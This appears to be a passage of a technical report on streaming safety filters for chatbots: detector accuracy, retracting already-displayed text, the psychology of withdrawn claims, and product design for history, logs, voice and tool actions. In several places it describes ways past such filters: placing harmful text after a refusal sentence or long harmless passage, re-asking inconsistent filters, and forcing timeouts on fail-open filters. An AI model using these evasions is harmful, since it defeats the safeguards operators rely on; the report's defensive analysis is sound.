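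By this measure, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best version of the probe, though the team notes that the method may underestimate how often attacks succeed. The truncation test shows how this could happen, since all 117 of its harmful fragments came from answers the classifier had flagged. The live trials, in which attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the finished system, are less prone to this problem because attackers could submit only what the system gave them.

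Errors in the test labels add further uncertainty. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate model and attributed about 19% to wrong labels in the tests and 18% to differences between the tests' rules and their own, though some errors had more than one cause. Developers have an interest in blaming the test, but if these figures are roughly right, a difference of one or two points between detectors means little.

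### Harmless answers cut short

A filter can also make the opposite error and stop an answer that would have turned out harmless. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a detector that blocks an answer at the word "overdose", although the answer is about preventing one.

Training on complete answers makes this error much more likely, and using a larger model didn't fix the problem in tests by Li and colleagues. Of the three classifiers they trained this way, the one with 7 billion parameters wrongly stopped 37% of harmless answers, compared with 21% for the one with 1.5 billion and 12% for the one with 0.5 billion.

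Detectors trained on unfinished text also make this error. Wang and colleagues ran several of them on four collections of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, using answers from GPT-4o. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each refusal was a mistake. They also attacked the systems with four kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average results.

| Detector | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Attacks that succeeded |
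|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, reading the complete answer | 17.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| FreoStream without its second check | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

In the first two rows, the streaming version refused more harmless answers but also stopped many more attacks. It may have over-blocked because it judged unfinished text, or simply because it was stricter. To find out how much of the over-blocking comes from judging unfinished text, the team would have to adjust both detectors until they stopped the same share of attacks, then compare how many harmless answers each refused.

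FreoStream adds a second check to a streaming detector. When the detector flags a token, another version of the same model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if this second check also finds it unsafe. The second check cut wrongful refusals from 28.7% to 7.2% and raised the share of attacks that got through by only 0.5 percentage points.

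That is a large improvement, but the second check takes time, and the protected model keeps writing while the check runs. The checking model may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. If a check took two seconds and the protected model wrote 50 tokens a second, the reader would receive another 100 tokens before the check finished, unless the service held them back. Neither column of the table counts the text delivered before a stop.

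Wang and colleagues chose requests that are likely to cause false alarms, so wrongful refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use. But even a low rate can affect many people. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 answers include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A detector that wrongly stops 1% of harmless answers would cut off 999 harmless answers and catch at most 100 harmful ones. If it wrongly stopped 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged, it would cut off about 50 harmless answers.

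### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would report how many harmful tokens reach the reader after the onset and how many harmless answers the system cuts off. If the first harmful token is number o and the last token to reach the reader is number s, the exposure for one answer is

max(0, s − o + 1) tokens.

In the pesticide answer, o is 301. The table shows how four imaginary detectors would perform on that answer and on a harmless answer to the same question.

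| What the detector does | Last token delivered | Harmful tokens delivered | Harmless twin | Counts as "caught" in an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the request and stops at once | 2 | 0 | Cut off | Yes |
| Recognises the turn | 310 | 10 | Completed | Yes |
| Reacts at the very end | 600 | 300 | Completed | Yes |
| Never reacts | 600 | 300 | Completed | No |

An ordinary test on harmful answers gives the first three detectors the same score, although only the second is very useful. Ranking them by exposure alone would favour the first, but its response to the harmless twin reveals its flaw.

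The false alarm rate and the share of harmful answers caught need to come from the same detector at the same threshold, because it is easy to improve one by making the other worse. In one experiment, Lenin and colleagues added 19,033 borderline answers labelled safe to the training data, without adding matching harmful answers. This halved the false alarm rate, but it also lowered the share of harmful answers caught by 17 percentage points.

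The test should also vary where the harmful text begins, since attackers can choose the position. An earlier detector by the same team failed when a harmful answer opened with one sentence of refusal, or when the harmful text came after a long harmless passage.

The hardest part of building such a test is finding the onset, the token where the harmful text begins. People often disagree about where it is, and discarding the answers they disagree on makes the test easier for the filter. Researchers can instead write the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so that the onset is known, but the joined answers may not resemble what models write for real users. A good test would probably use both kinds of answers and report the results separately.

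The test should report the largest exposures as well as the average, which can hide the worst cases. If 99 answers each release two harmful tokens and one releases 300, the average is about five. Someone should also judge what the delivered text contains, as Sharma and colleagues did with their fragments. Ten tokens are enough to give the fatal dose of a medicine, while a vague threat to "make something dangerous" may run to 100 tokens without containing anything useful to the reader.

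## Does removing text that has been read undo the harm?

When a filter reacts late, some of the text has already reached the reader, and the service can only remove it from the screen. Users have seen several chatbots do this, though in the best-documented cases most people would not call the removed text dangerous.

404 Media's *Microsoft's AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a small example. A Reddit user asked Microsoft's Copilot what "gyatt" means, and it began to explain that the word is slang, an exclamation people mostly use on seeing a large bottom. Copilot then stopped mid-sentence, deleted what it had written and displayed "Hmm…let's try a different topic. Sorry about that".

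### DeepSeek's disappearing answers

When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek started to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same to several paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghur minority, as Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*.

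Reporters asked the app ten politically sensitive questions for NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*, and found that it might withdraw an answer on one attempt and leave it up on another. One long answer about the Great Firewall, China's system of internet controls, mentioned censorship and international criticism before it vanished. A version that stayed on the screen mentioned neither, and praised the government for providing "a wholesome cyberspace". The app even removed a greeting to a Taiwanese friend.

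In a test described in Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, the tester asked DeepSeek about secret ways to fund Tibetan independence protests. DeepSeek displayed a detailed answer, which mostly urged the user to obey the law, but the app replaced it as soon as it was complete. When the tester repeated the prompt in a new chat, the full answer stayed on screen.

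The removal seems to happen in DeepSeek's app and website, not in the model itself. NBC News found no similar censorship when people ran the model on their own computers. Meyer tried a version small enough for a laptop, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. That version was a different model trained to imitate DeepSeek's, so Meyer's result is weak evidence by itself.

Later in 2025, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The clearest case in its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, is a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. DeepSeek named several scientists, but the whole list vanished when the first three letters of Liu Xiaobo's name appeared. Liu, a writer, won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention.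 A comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also disappeared. These examples show that DeepSeek was still withdrawing text, but the group doesn't report how often this happened.

### What the computer had already received

The most systematic evidence comes from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 resulting queries to five services five times. They also decrypted the traffic between the services and their own computer to compare what the computer received with what appeared on the screen.

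The network traffic suggests that a separate filter removes the text. A normal DeepSeek answer ended with the reason "stop", while a withdrawn one ended with "content_filter", and the browser then replaced its text with an error message. The table shows what was left after each service blocked an answer it had started to send.

| Service | What the screen showed | What the computer had received |
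|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen | An error message | On average, nearly the whole answer |
| Kimi | An error message | A smaller part of the answer |
| Doubao | A refusal that looked like an ordinary reply | Most of the answer |
| Baidu-Chat | Part of the answer, sometimes only a word or two | The whole answer |

One of the withdrawn answers, Qwen's reply to "Who is the leader of China?", named Xi Jinping in its first sentence. Someone who reads four words a second would reach the name within about three seconds and would still know it after the sentence was deleted.

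The team counted 349 queries for which a service blocked an answer partway at least once. There were only 240 queries, so the count must treat each service separately. Services blocked answers to only 29 of the 349, or about 8%, in all five runs. They blocked questions far more consistently, and four of the five services blocked the same questions every time. This makes sense, because the question stays the same between runs, while a model may use a forbidden name in one answer but not the next.

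Ablove and colleagues collected these results in March 2025 and published them in February 2026. All five services changed in the first months of 2025 alone, so the details may be different now.

### What deletion cannot reach

Deleting text doesn't remove it from the reader's memory or from any copies and screenshots they have already made, and those copies can spread widely. 404 Media printed the definition that Copilot had deleted, and NBC News quoted the deleted answer about the Great Firewall at length. The removals led to articles that let anyone read text first shown to one person.

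Software can also act on an answer before a verdict arrives. A voice assistant may read an answer aloud as it streams, or a coding tool may run a command as soon as the model has written it. Removing the text afterwards doesn't undo either action, so a late verdict can only stop whatever comes next.

Someone determined to keep the text can record it automatically instead of rushing to copy it. In the experiment by Ablove and colleagues, a program recorded all the traffic, including the withdrawn answers. The recording also contained the web links that the services had found before they blocked an answer, an average of 18 per query for DeepSeek and 27 for Kimi. The computer had all of these links, even those the browser didn't display.

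### What deletion reveals

A reader learns from an outright refusal that the subject is off limits. When a chatbot starts to answer and then deletes the text, the reader also learns that the model had an answer, and can often guess which words set off the filter. The testers from Reporters Without Borders could connect the disappearance of the Nobel list to one name because they were watching when that name appeared. Such guesses can be wrong, because a filter that lags by hundreds of characters may be reacting to text well before the last visible word.

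A reader who sees an answer deleted also learns that it may be worth asking again. Suppose a service withdraws its answer to some question on 60% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so a reader who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one answer that stays. A filter that checks text before display would let through just as many answers if it were equally inconsistent, but a reader who has seen only refusals has less reason to keep asking.

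Removing text after it is shown also makes a filter's mistakes more visible. Copilot deleted its definition of "gyatt", which was roughly what a slang dictionary would print and contained nothing worse than a rude word. If a filter had blocked the definition before display, the user would have seen only an unremarkable refusal. Instead, they saw a useful answer disappear, and the story reached the press.

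### Why a withdrawn claim can keep its influence

Psychologists have studied what happens when people read something and then learn that it was wrong. In the standard experiment, one group reads in a report that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later in the same report that they did not. A second group never sees the correction, and a third never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. People who read the correction usually rely on the liquids less in their answers than those who don't, but often still more than people who never read about them, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*.

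This is the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that it occurs even in people who remember the correction or were warned about the effect beforehand. So a reader may know that a chatbot withdrew a claim and still reason as if it were true.

*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares the two main explanations for why people keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. One is that people sometimes recall the claim without recalling its correction. The other is that people build a mental model of what happened. Retracting the cause of a fire, for example, leaves a gap in the model, and an account with a wrong cause may feel better than an account with none. If the second explanation is right, replacing a chatbot's text with blank space is a poor correction, because it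 gives readers nothing to fill the gap.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Researchers often measure it with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *Debunking* (Chan and others, 2017), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies, covered 6,878 people. False claims shifted beliefs by a d of 2.41 to 3.08, which is very large. The d was 1.14 to 1.33 for corrections and 0.75 to 1.06 for the influence that persisted after a correction.

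Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that much less influence remained after correction. The correlation was −0.05, equivalent to a d of only about 0.1. This suggests that corrections remove almost all of the influence, whereas the other analysis suggests that a large part remains. The two results differ too much for either to serve as an estimate for chatbots.

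### A dispute about whether corrections work

A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not statistically significant). If corrections did nothing, a chatbot's notice would be pointless. But Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the result came from mixing two different measurements.

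The original analysis pooled the effect of corrections with the influence that remained after them, which it gave a minus sign. Suppose a false claim raises belief by 1 point and a correction then lowers it by half a point. The correction effect is 0.5 and the remaining influence is counted as −0.5, so their average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the false claim's effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, defended the combined measure but agreed that corrections have an effect. Measured separately, the correction effect in their data is d = 0.39. They also found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which a correction failed, so the true effect may be smaller. On either side's reading, correcting a false scientific claim reduces its influence but does not eliminate it.

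### Jurors who hear what they should not

Courts face a problem closer to the chatbot's. A witness mentions something that the rules of evidence exclude, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. The information may be true, as a withdrawn answer may be, but the jury has to act as though it hadn't heard it.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to disregard it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason.

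The reason given for disregarding information seems to matter. In an experiment with a wiretap recording, the judge told some mock jurors that it was inadmissible because the police had obtained it illegally, and told others that it was unreliable. More of the first group voted to convict. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so jurors may have seen no reason to stop believing it. DeepSeek's "beyond my current scope" message also gives readers no reason to doubt the text it replaced.

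*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, a review by Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), includes that experiment and describes two theories of why jurors fail to disregard what they have heard. One is that trying not to think about something takes effort, and a person whose mind is already busy becomes more sensitive to the thing they want to ignore. The other is reactance, the urge to take back a restricted freedom. According to this theory, a juror told to ignore evidence gives it more attention, especially if the judge is forceful.

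In research at the University of Chicago in the 1950s, some mock jurors learned that the defendant had insurance. Those whom the judge told to disregard it awarded more money than those who heard about it without any objection. But *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that jurors sometimes try so hard to be fair that they lean towards the defendant.

Sandberg and colleagues tested four ways of helping jurors disregard a defendant's old conviction:

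- the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motive for mentioning it
- the judge explained that an old conviction is less relevant
- jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence
- jurors gave advice to help future jurors do so

In the first trial, with 322 people, the predicted chance of a "not guilty" vote was 48% with none of these measures and 60% with all four. This was the only significant result among the 15 effects tested, and the team did not correct for testing so many. If none of the measures did anything, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one significant result.

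The second trial had 624 people. The odds of a conviction were 1.47 times as high with the judge's instruction alone as with all four measures added, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test. The differences across all four groups were not significant. People who heard about the old conviction without any objection were hardly more likely to convict than people who never heard about it. With so little bias to remove, the trial couldn't show whether the measures remove it. The evidence for giving a reason comes more from the older studies than from these two trials.

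### How far this applies to chatbots

No published experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot's answer, removed it, and measured what they then believed or did. Applying these findings to chatbots is therefore an inference, and the situations differ in important ways.

Participants in the fire experiment learn from the correction that the claim is false. A stock line about changing the subject doesn't give readers that information, so it may work even less well than the corrections in these studies. On the other hand, participants usually read the whole report, while a chatbot may withdraw text before the reader gets far. Jurors also have to reach a verdict on the subject straight away, whereas someone who asked about slang can move on.

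Reactance is the most speculative part of the comparison. A disappearing answer looks more like censorship than an ordinary refusal does, and it might make people more curious or more inclined to believe what they saw. Many people posted about DeepSeek's vanishing answers, but the app was new and widely discussed, and the posts don't show whether anyone trusted the deleted text more or looked for it elsewhere.

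An experiment modelled on the fire study could settle much of this. One group would never see a false passage, another would see it and keep it, a third would see it for a few seconds before a stock line replaced it, and a fourth would get an explanation instead of the stock line. The researchers would question all four groups about the subject immediately and again a week later. The difference between the first and third groups would show how much harm remains after an ordinary deletion.

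### What removal still achieves

The psychological findings apply only to text that someone has read. At the reading and writing speeds used earlier, a steady reader has read only about a tenth of a 600-token answer by the time it is complete, so deleting it then still prevents them from reading the rest.

Removal also prevents later uses of the text. The reader can't return to it the next day, show it to a friend or paste it into a message, and somebody else who picks up the phone won't find it. For long or technical text this may matter more than the first reading, because few people can reproduce a page of instructions after one look. (It works only if the service also deals with the copy in the saved conversation.)

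The notice that replaces the text can also undo some of the harm if it explains what was wrong. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) pooled 65 attempts to correct misinformation. The average correlation between receiving a correction and holding a more accurate belief was 0.35. For corrections that appealed to coherence, for example by offering a better explanation of the facts, it was 0.55. Correcting people afterwards also worked better than warning them in advance (0.38 compared with 0.16), which is mildly encouraging for a service that can only act after the text has been shown.

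Those averages probably overstate what a notice could do in a real product. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had invented, but 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Brevity may also limit a notice's effect. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) studied corrections that social media users write to each other in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and found small effects. Adding a link to a fact-check made little difference.

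In other respects a chatbot is well placed to correct its own text. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay. A chatbot's notice comes from the same source, usually within seconds. But false claims are harder to correct when they came from a source people consider credible, and many people trust their chatbot. The benefit of a correction may also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders made corrections last longer, although users would soon tire of a chatbot that kept bringing up an old mistake.

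### How much removal recovers, by kind of harm

Removing text probably undoes the most harm when the problem is copyright. If a chatbot displays the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the harm is to the song's owner, not the reader, and it comes mainly from copies that people keep or pass on. Deleting the lyrics within seconds prevents most of that harm, except from copies already saved. It doesn't restore the legal protection that Microsoft's terms give its customer, so removal may help that company less than it helps the song's owner.

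False claims are the only kind of harm that a notice can directly reverse. Suppose a chatbot recommends drinking bleach as a cure, and a filter removes the text a few seconds later. Without an explanation, a reader who distrusts doctors might conclude that the cure works and that the company is hiding it. A notice that bleach is poisonous and cures nothing gives the reader a reason to drop the idea. But the notice has to mention bleach, which a company may be reluctant to allow, and it can't help someone who closed the app after reading the first line.

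False claims about a person may be easier to undo. In three experiments in *Did he or didn’t he?*, a single false, negative claim badly damaged people's impression of someone. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two. The retractions were explicit, so these results support telling readers that an accusation was false, but they don't show that silently deleting it would have the same effect.

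An insult aimed at the reader is different because it hurts on first reading and contains no factual claim to correct. Deleting it spares the reader from seeing it again each time they open the conversation. An apology might help more than deletion, and cheerfully suggesting a new subject might make things worse. If the insult is about someone else, removing it quickly can prevent most of the harm, since that person may never see it unless the reader passes it on.

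When the text contains private data, whether removing it undoes the harm depends on who read it. If a bank's chatbot reveals another customer's phone number to someone who has no interest in it, quick deletion may prevent nearly all of the practical harm, because the reader will probably forget the number. If the reader is a violent former partner looking for an address, deletion doesn't help, because they need to see the address only once. Explaining the removal is also risky, because a notice such as "we removed another customer's phone number" confirms that the number was real. A vaguer notice leaves open the possibility that the model made it up.

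Removing dangerous instructions mainly helps with readers who were unlikely to use them. A 225-word recipe for poison is hard to remember, so deleting it should work on someone who came across it by accident, but that person poses little risk. Someone who wanted the recipe has good reason to record the screen or ask again until an answer isn't removed. If the dangerous part is a single fact, such as a fatal dose, which is easy to remember, removal does almost nothing even for accidental readers.

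A correction doesn't help with a working recipe either, because the recipe's accuracy is what makes it dangerous. Telling readers that it was dangerous gives them a warning they probably didn't need and confirms that the recipe was worth having.

Text that encourages self-harm may be the hardest to make up for, because the reader may be in crisis when it appears and may act on it soon afterwards. One sentence can be enough to cause harm, even if most of the answer goes unread. Removing the text does stop the person from rereading it. The message that replaces it probably matters a great deal. Someone who has just described wanting to die could easily feel rejected if the conversation is replaced by an invitation to talk about something else. A message that stays with the subject and offers a way to reach a person would be kinder and probably safer, though it would not undo the effect of what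 the reader had already seen.

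## What each approach demands of the product, and how to choose

Suppose a check flags the pesticide answer after it has appeared on the screen, and the app removes it. By then the server may have saved the answer to the user's conversation history, copied it to a laptop and sent its opening line to a phone as a notification. The developer has to deal with those copies too, and decide what to include in the model's input when the user sends another message.

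### Copies beyond the screen

A service that shows text before checking it has to find every copy of anything it later removes. The app can try to withdraw a notification from a phone, but the user may already have read it, and an offline laptop keeps its copy until it reconnects. A service that checks the whole answer first avoids most of this work, and the saved conversation contains only a notice in place of a blocked answer.

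The app can avoid most of these problems by showing the answer on one screen and waiting for the final verdict before it saves the text, copies it to other devices or sends a notification. The user loses very little, since few people switch devices in the middle of an answer.

| | Check first | Show first, withdraw later | Stop partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | A notice | The app deletes the text and shows a notice | A fragment, unless the app clears it |
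| Saved conversation | Only the notice | The server must replace the saved answer | The server must keep or drop the fragment |
| Other devices, notifications | Nothing to recall | Every copy needs a delete instruction | The same, for the fragment |
| The model's next turn | The model reads the notice | The server must take the answer out of the history | The server must take out or mark the fragment |
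| Log | Text and verdict | Also what reached the reader | Also where the answer stopped |

### What the model rereads

A chatbot can usually refer to what it wrote earlier only because the app sends the previous messages back to the model with each new one. If the app clears the screen but not this history, the model still receives the poison instructions. The user can write "put that in a numbered list" or "translate it into French" without remembering the answer, and the filter then has to catch the same content in a new form. Even without such a request, the model may produce more of the same kind of content, because the history includes an earlier answer that complied.

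A harmless-looking follow-up question can also get a bad answer. If the conversation history still contains a removed claim that bleach is a cure, the next answer may build on it, and the user can no longer see where the idea came from.

With Claude, keeping the history causes a different problem. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or to clear the whole conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. A user who is refused an answer about pesticides and then asks for a soup recipe could be refused again. Removing one turn is usually better than clearing everything because it keeps the rest of the conversation. But the model then lacks the context to answer "why did you delete that?", so the app could replace the turn with a short neutral line, such as "an answer was withdrawn here".

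Developers can make this mistake by copying sample code. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* includes a retry routine that adds the failed answer to the history and prompts the model to try again. This suits the example check, which counts sentences, because the model needs the overlong answer in order to shorten it. A developer who copied the routine for a harmful-content check would send the harmful answer back to the model at every retry.

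Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a service can pass a request to a second Claude model when a classifier stops the first. If the answer is being streamed, the second model continues from the text the first one wrote, and the reader keeps that text. If it isn't, the service drops the partial answer and the second model starts again without seeing it. Continuing is convenient when the partial answer is a harmless opening, but if the classifier reacted late, the harmful lines stay in both the text the second model continues from and the saved conversation. When no second model takes over, Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial answer.

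### Logs and bills

The log should keep a copy of the blocked or removed text, even though the history should not. Without that copy, nobody can investigate a complaint or find out why the filter made a mistake. A useful entry records the text, the score, the threshold and the last character that reached the reader. Few employees should have access to the log, and its entries should expire. Otherwise, in the bank example, the customer's phone number could also leak from the log.

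Ordinary monitoring can miss blocked answers. Claude's refusals arrive with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so Anthropic warns that monitors that count errors will miss them. NVIDIA's toolkit sends an error, but as data inside the stream. NVIDIA's example program prints whatever arrives, so an app built the same way would show the reader the raw error data instead of a readable notice.

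Discarded text also costs money. In both of its filtering modes, Microsoft charges for the prompt and for the tokens the model generated before the filter acted. A service that generated the whole pesticide answer before checking it would therefore pay for 600 output tokens, while one that stopped at token 310 would save almost half of that.

Anthropic also charges for an answer that a classifier stops partway. When the refusal comes before any output, it charges in only three categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The charge is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic measures few false positives in these categories, so legitimate users seldom pay for the classifier's mistakes. An app with a monthly message limit could follow the same principle by not counting a message toward the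 limit whenever it withdraws the answer.

### What the notice should contain

OpenAI has used both specific and vague notices. According to an earlier version of its help page, some older models and apps displayed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", while newer ones display "This content can't be shown". The newer wording avoids accusing a security researcher with a good reason to ask, but it doesn't hint at what to change. The current page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, suggests asking a narrower question with a defensive purpose, but adds that rephrasing doesn't guarantee an answer.

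Anthropic's refusals can include a category, such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation that the developer may display. Either may be missing, so the app needs a notice that works without them. Naming the broad subject seems a reasonable compromise. Most attackers already know which subject they asked about, but quoting the sentence that triggered the filter would help them rewrite it.

The notice shown to readers also depends on the approach. If the text was filtered before display, readers need to know only that no answer is coming, but if it was removed after they saw it, they may wonder whether it was false, dangerous or rude.

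### Removing part of an answer

Removing only the flagged passage works when the rest can stand alone, such as when the app removes a phone number from a useful reply. It fails for a poison recipe, because the remaining steps may let the reader work out the missing one. A sentence such as "take it twice a day" can also become dangerous if the app removes the warning before it.

The filter also has to report where the problem is. Azure's offsets give a rough range. Portkey's sample verdict includes the failed check and the reason but no position, so the app would have to find the passage itself or withdraw the whole answer. When in doubt, removing the whole answer is safer, but a false alarm then removes more acceptable text.

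### Letting people appeal

A reader who never saw the blocked answer can hardly argue that it was harmless, so an appeal against pre-display filtering depends on a log of the answer. After a retraction, the reader knows roughly what was removed. If the appeal succeeds, the service needs a saved copy to restore, because asking the model again may produce a different answer.

The channels OpenAI describes are better suited to repeated problems than to a single lost answer. Users can give a response a thumbs-down, but the earlier version of the help page warned that this does not immediately lift checks on an account. OpenAI says people whose legitimate requests keep failing can contact support with the exact message, the time and the request ID. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers whose access to its cybersecurity models has been limited can ask support to restore it before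 a seven-day period ends.

A review that takes days doesn't help someone who needed the answer at once. It is mainly useful for correcting the filter. A quick automatic second check would probably help that person more, provided it uses a different classifier that doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

### When the filter does not answer

If a filter crashes or runs out of time, a service that checks text before showing it must either release the text unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

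Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers a minute, one in 2,000 of them is harmful, and its filter goes down for ten minutes. If the service fails open, showing answers unfiltered, it lets out about five harmful ones. If it fails closed, showing no answers until the filter is back, it blocks those five along with 9,995 harmless ones. Failing open is easy to defend for a recipe website, but much harder to defend for a chatbot that teenagers use when they are in distress.

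These figures assume that the filter fails at random. If some kinds of text reliably make it time out, attackers will ask for them, and a service that fails open will show them that text unfiltered. When the filter fails, a service can avoid both showing everything and withholding everything by falling back to a simpler filter or withholding only text on sensitive subjects.

A service that shows text first has mostly committed to releasing it, because the reader already has the text when the deadline passes. The service could still retract every answer that lacks a verdict, but in this example almost 10,000 people would see a harmless answer disappear.

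It is easy to overlook what a product does by default when the filter returns no verdict. Azure's filter lets text through when it fails to run, and Portkey's sample code treats a missing verdict as a pass. Portkey includes verdicts in the stream only if the developer changes a compatibility setting, so a developer who copied the code and forgot the setting would approve every answer, including those the filter had rejected.

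The security company Arcjet chose different defaults for text and actions. Its direct check on text fails open, meaning it lets text through if the check itself fails, and *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* warns that "An ALLOW isn't proof the rules ran". Arcjet's check on tool calls, the instructions a model writes for other software to carry out, denies the action by default.

### Spoken answers

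An app that speaks its output can't take back a sentence once the user has heard it, the way it could delete a paragraph from the screen. But speech is slower than text, which gives a filter more time to check each sentence before it is played.

The filter described in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* checks the transcript of the model's speech every 100 characters and again at the end. The software usually produces the transcript faster than it plays the audio, so the filter can often stop a harmful sentence before the user hears it. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this works. Under the earlier assumptions, the model takes half a second to write 100 characters at 50 tokens a second, and the check takes another 0.3 seconds. Speech at 150 words a minute covers two words in that time.

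For long spoken answers, even a check on the complete transcript could finish in time. The 600-token pesticide answer would be generated and checked after 12.3 seconds, when the listener had heard about 31 words. The poison instructions would not begin until a minute and a half in. If the answer were displayed as text, the same check would finish after the whole answer was on the screen. The check would also be too late with a voice model that generated speech only as fast as it played.

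An app that connects through WebSocket, one of several connection types that OpenAI supports, must stop playback itself when a response is cut off. According to OpenAI's guide to its Python software, the filter sends its alert as an event rather than an exception, the kind of error that halts a program. So an app that doesn't listen for the event could miss the alert.

History also works differently when the user interrupts. The software cuts the saved answer back to what the user heard, which is what the model should reread. An interrupted response has no final transcript, so a developer who needs to log it has to save the pieces as they arrive.

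OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards in the company's voice product, whose models can listen and talk at the same time. When a check finds something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text, or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Showing this information as text is sensible, since a person in distress may not remember a phone number heard once. The card doesn't report how many words people hear before an interruption.

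If users must not hear even two harmful words, a developer can use a chain of three separate programs. The first turns the user's speech into text, the second writes the answer, and the third reads it aloud only after it has been approved. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends this design for customer support and for work that needs many approvals. As with filtering text before display, the user has to wait for the check, in this case in silence.

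### Actions

When an assistant cancels an order, it changes something outside the conversation, so deleting the sentence "I have cancelled your order" doesn't restore the order. A second action, such as placing the order again, can sometimes repair the first, but the item may have sold out.

An output filter may also miss actions taken before the final answer. *Guardrails and human review* explains that in OpenAI's software for building agents, output checks run only on the agent that produces the final answer. In a chain of agents, an earlier one could cancel an order before any output check ran. Input checks have a similar gap because they run alongside the model by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tools by the time a check fails.

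The check therefore has to sit directly in front of the action. AWS describes one that inspects the details the agent is about to send to a tool, and cancels the call if it finds a problem. AWS calls this a gap that filters on the model itself don't cover. For sensitive actions, OpenAI's software can also wait for a person:

1. The model asks to cancel order 123.
2. The software records the request and pauses without cancelling anything.
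3. The app shows the request to a person, who approves or rejects it.
4. The run resumes from the point where it paused, even if the decision took hours.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed action against the written scope of the job, including the target and the permitted dates. It advises them to block an action if it is outside the scope or if the reviewer doesn't respond in time.

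An app that streams output should also wait until the turn has finished before it acts on a tool call, because a classifier may stop the answer after the model has written the call. If another Claude model takes over, Anthropic tells developers to drop the first model's calls to the app's own tools from the history on the next turn. If the app had already carried out one of those calls, the conversation would hold no record of it, and the model might order the same item twice.

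A delay also matters less here than it does for text. Nobody reads a cancellation as it is being written, so users usually won't notice a one-second check before it.

### Stricter timing for some accounts

A service can delay answers for some users and not others. OpenAI's developer documentation describes delayed streaming as a mild first response to a user who may be breaking its rules. The service holds that user's answers while it runs additional checks, and starts streaming an answer only if it passes. OpenAI suggests that apps show a loading spinner during the wait.

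To single out one user, OpenAI needs to know which requests come from the same person. Developers can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that represents the user without revealing their name. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

Delaying a whole account also delays its harmless requests. According to the earlier help page, the extra checks could temporarily apply to every request from an account, whatever the subject, and new risky activity could extend them. A biologist who asks many legitimate questions about viruses might then wait longer for a packing list. OpenAI did let users retry the request on a faster but less capable model that doesn't use these checks.

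### Holding the stream when suspicion rises

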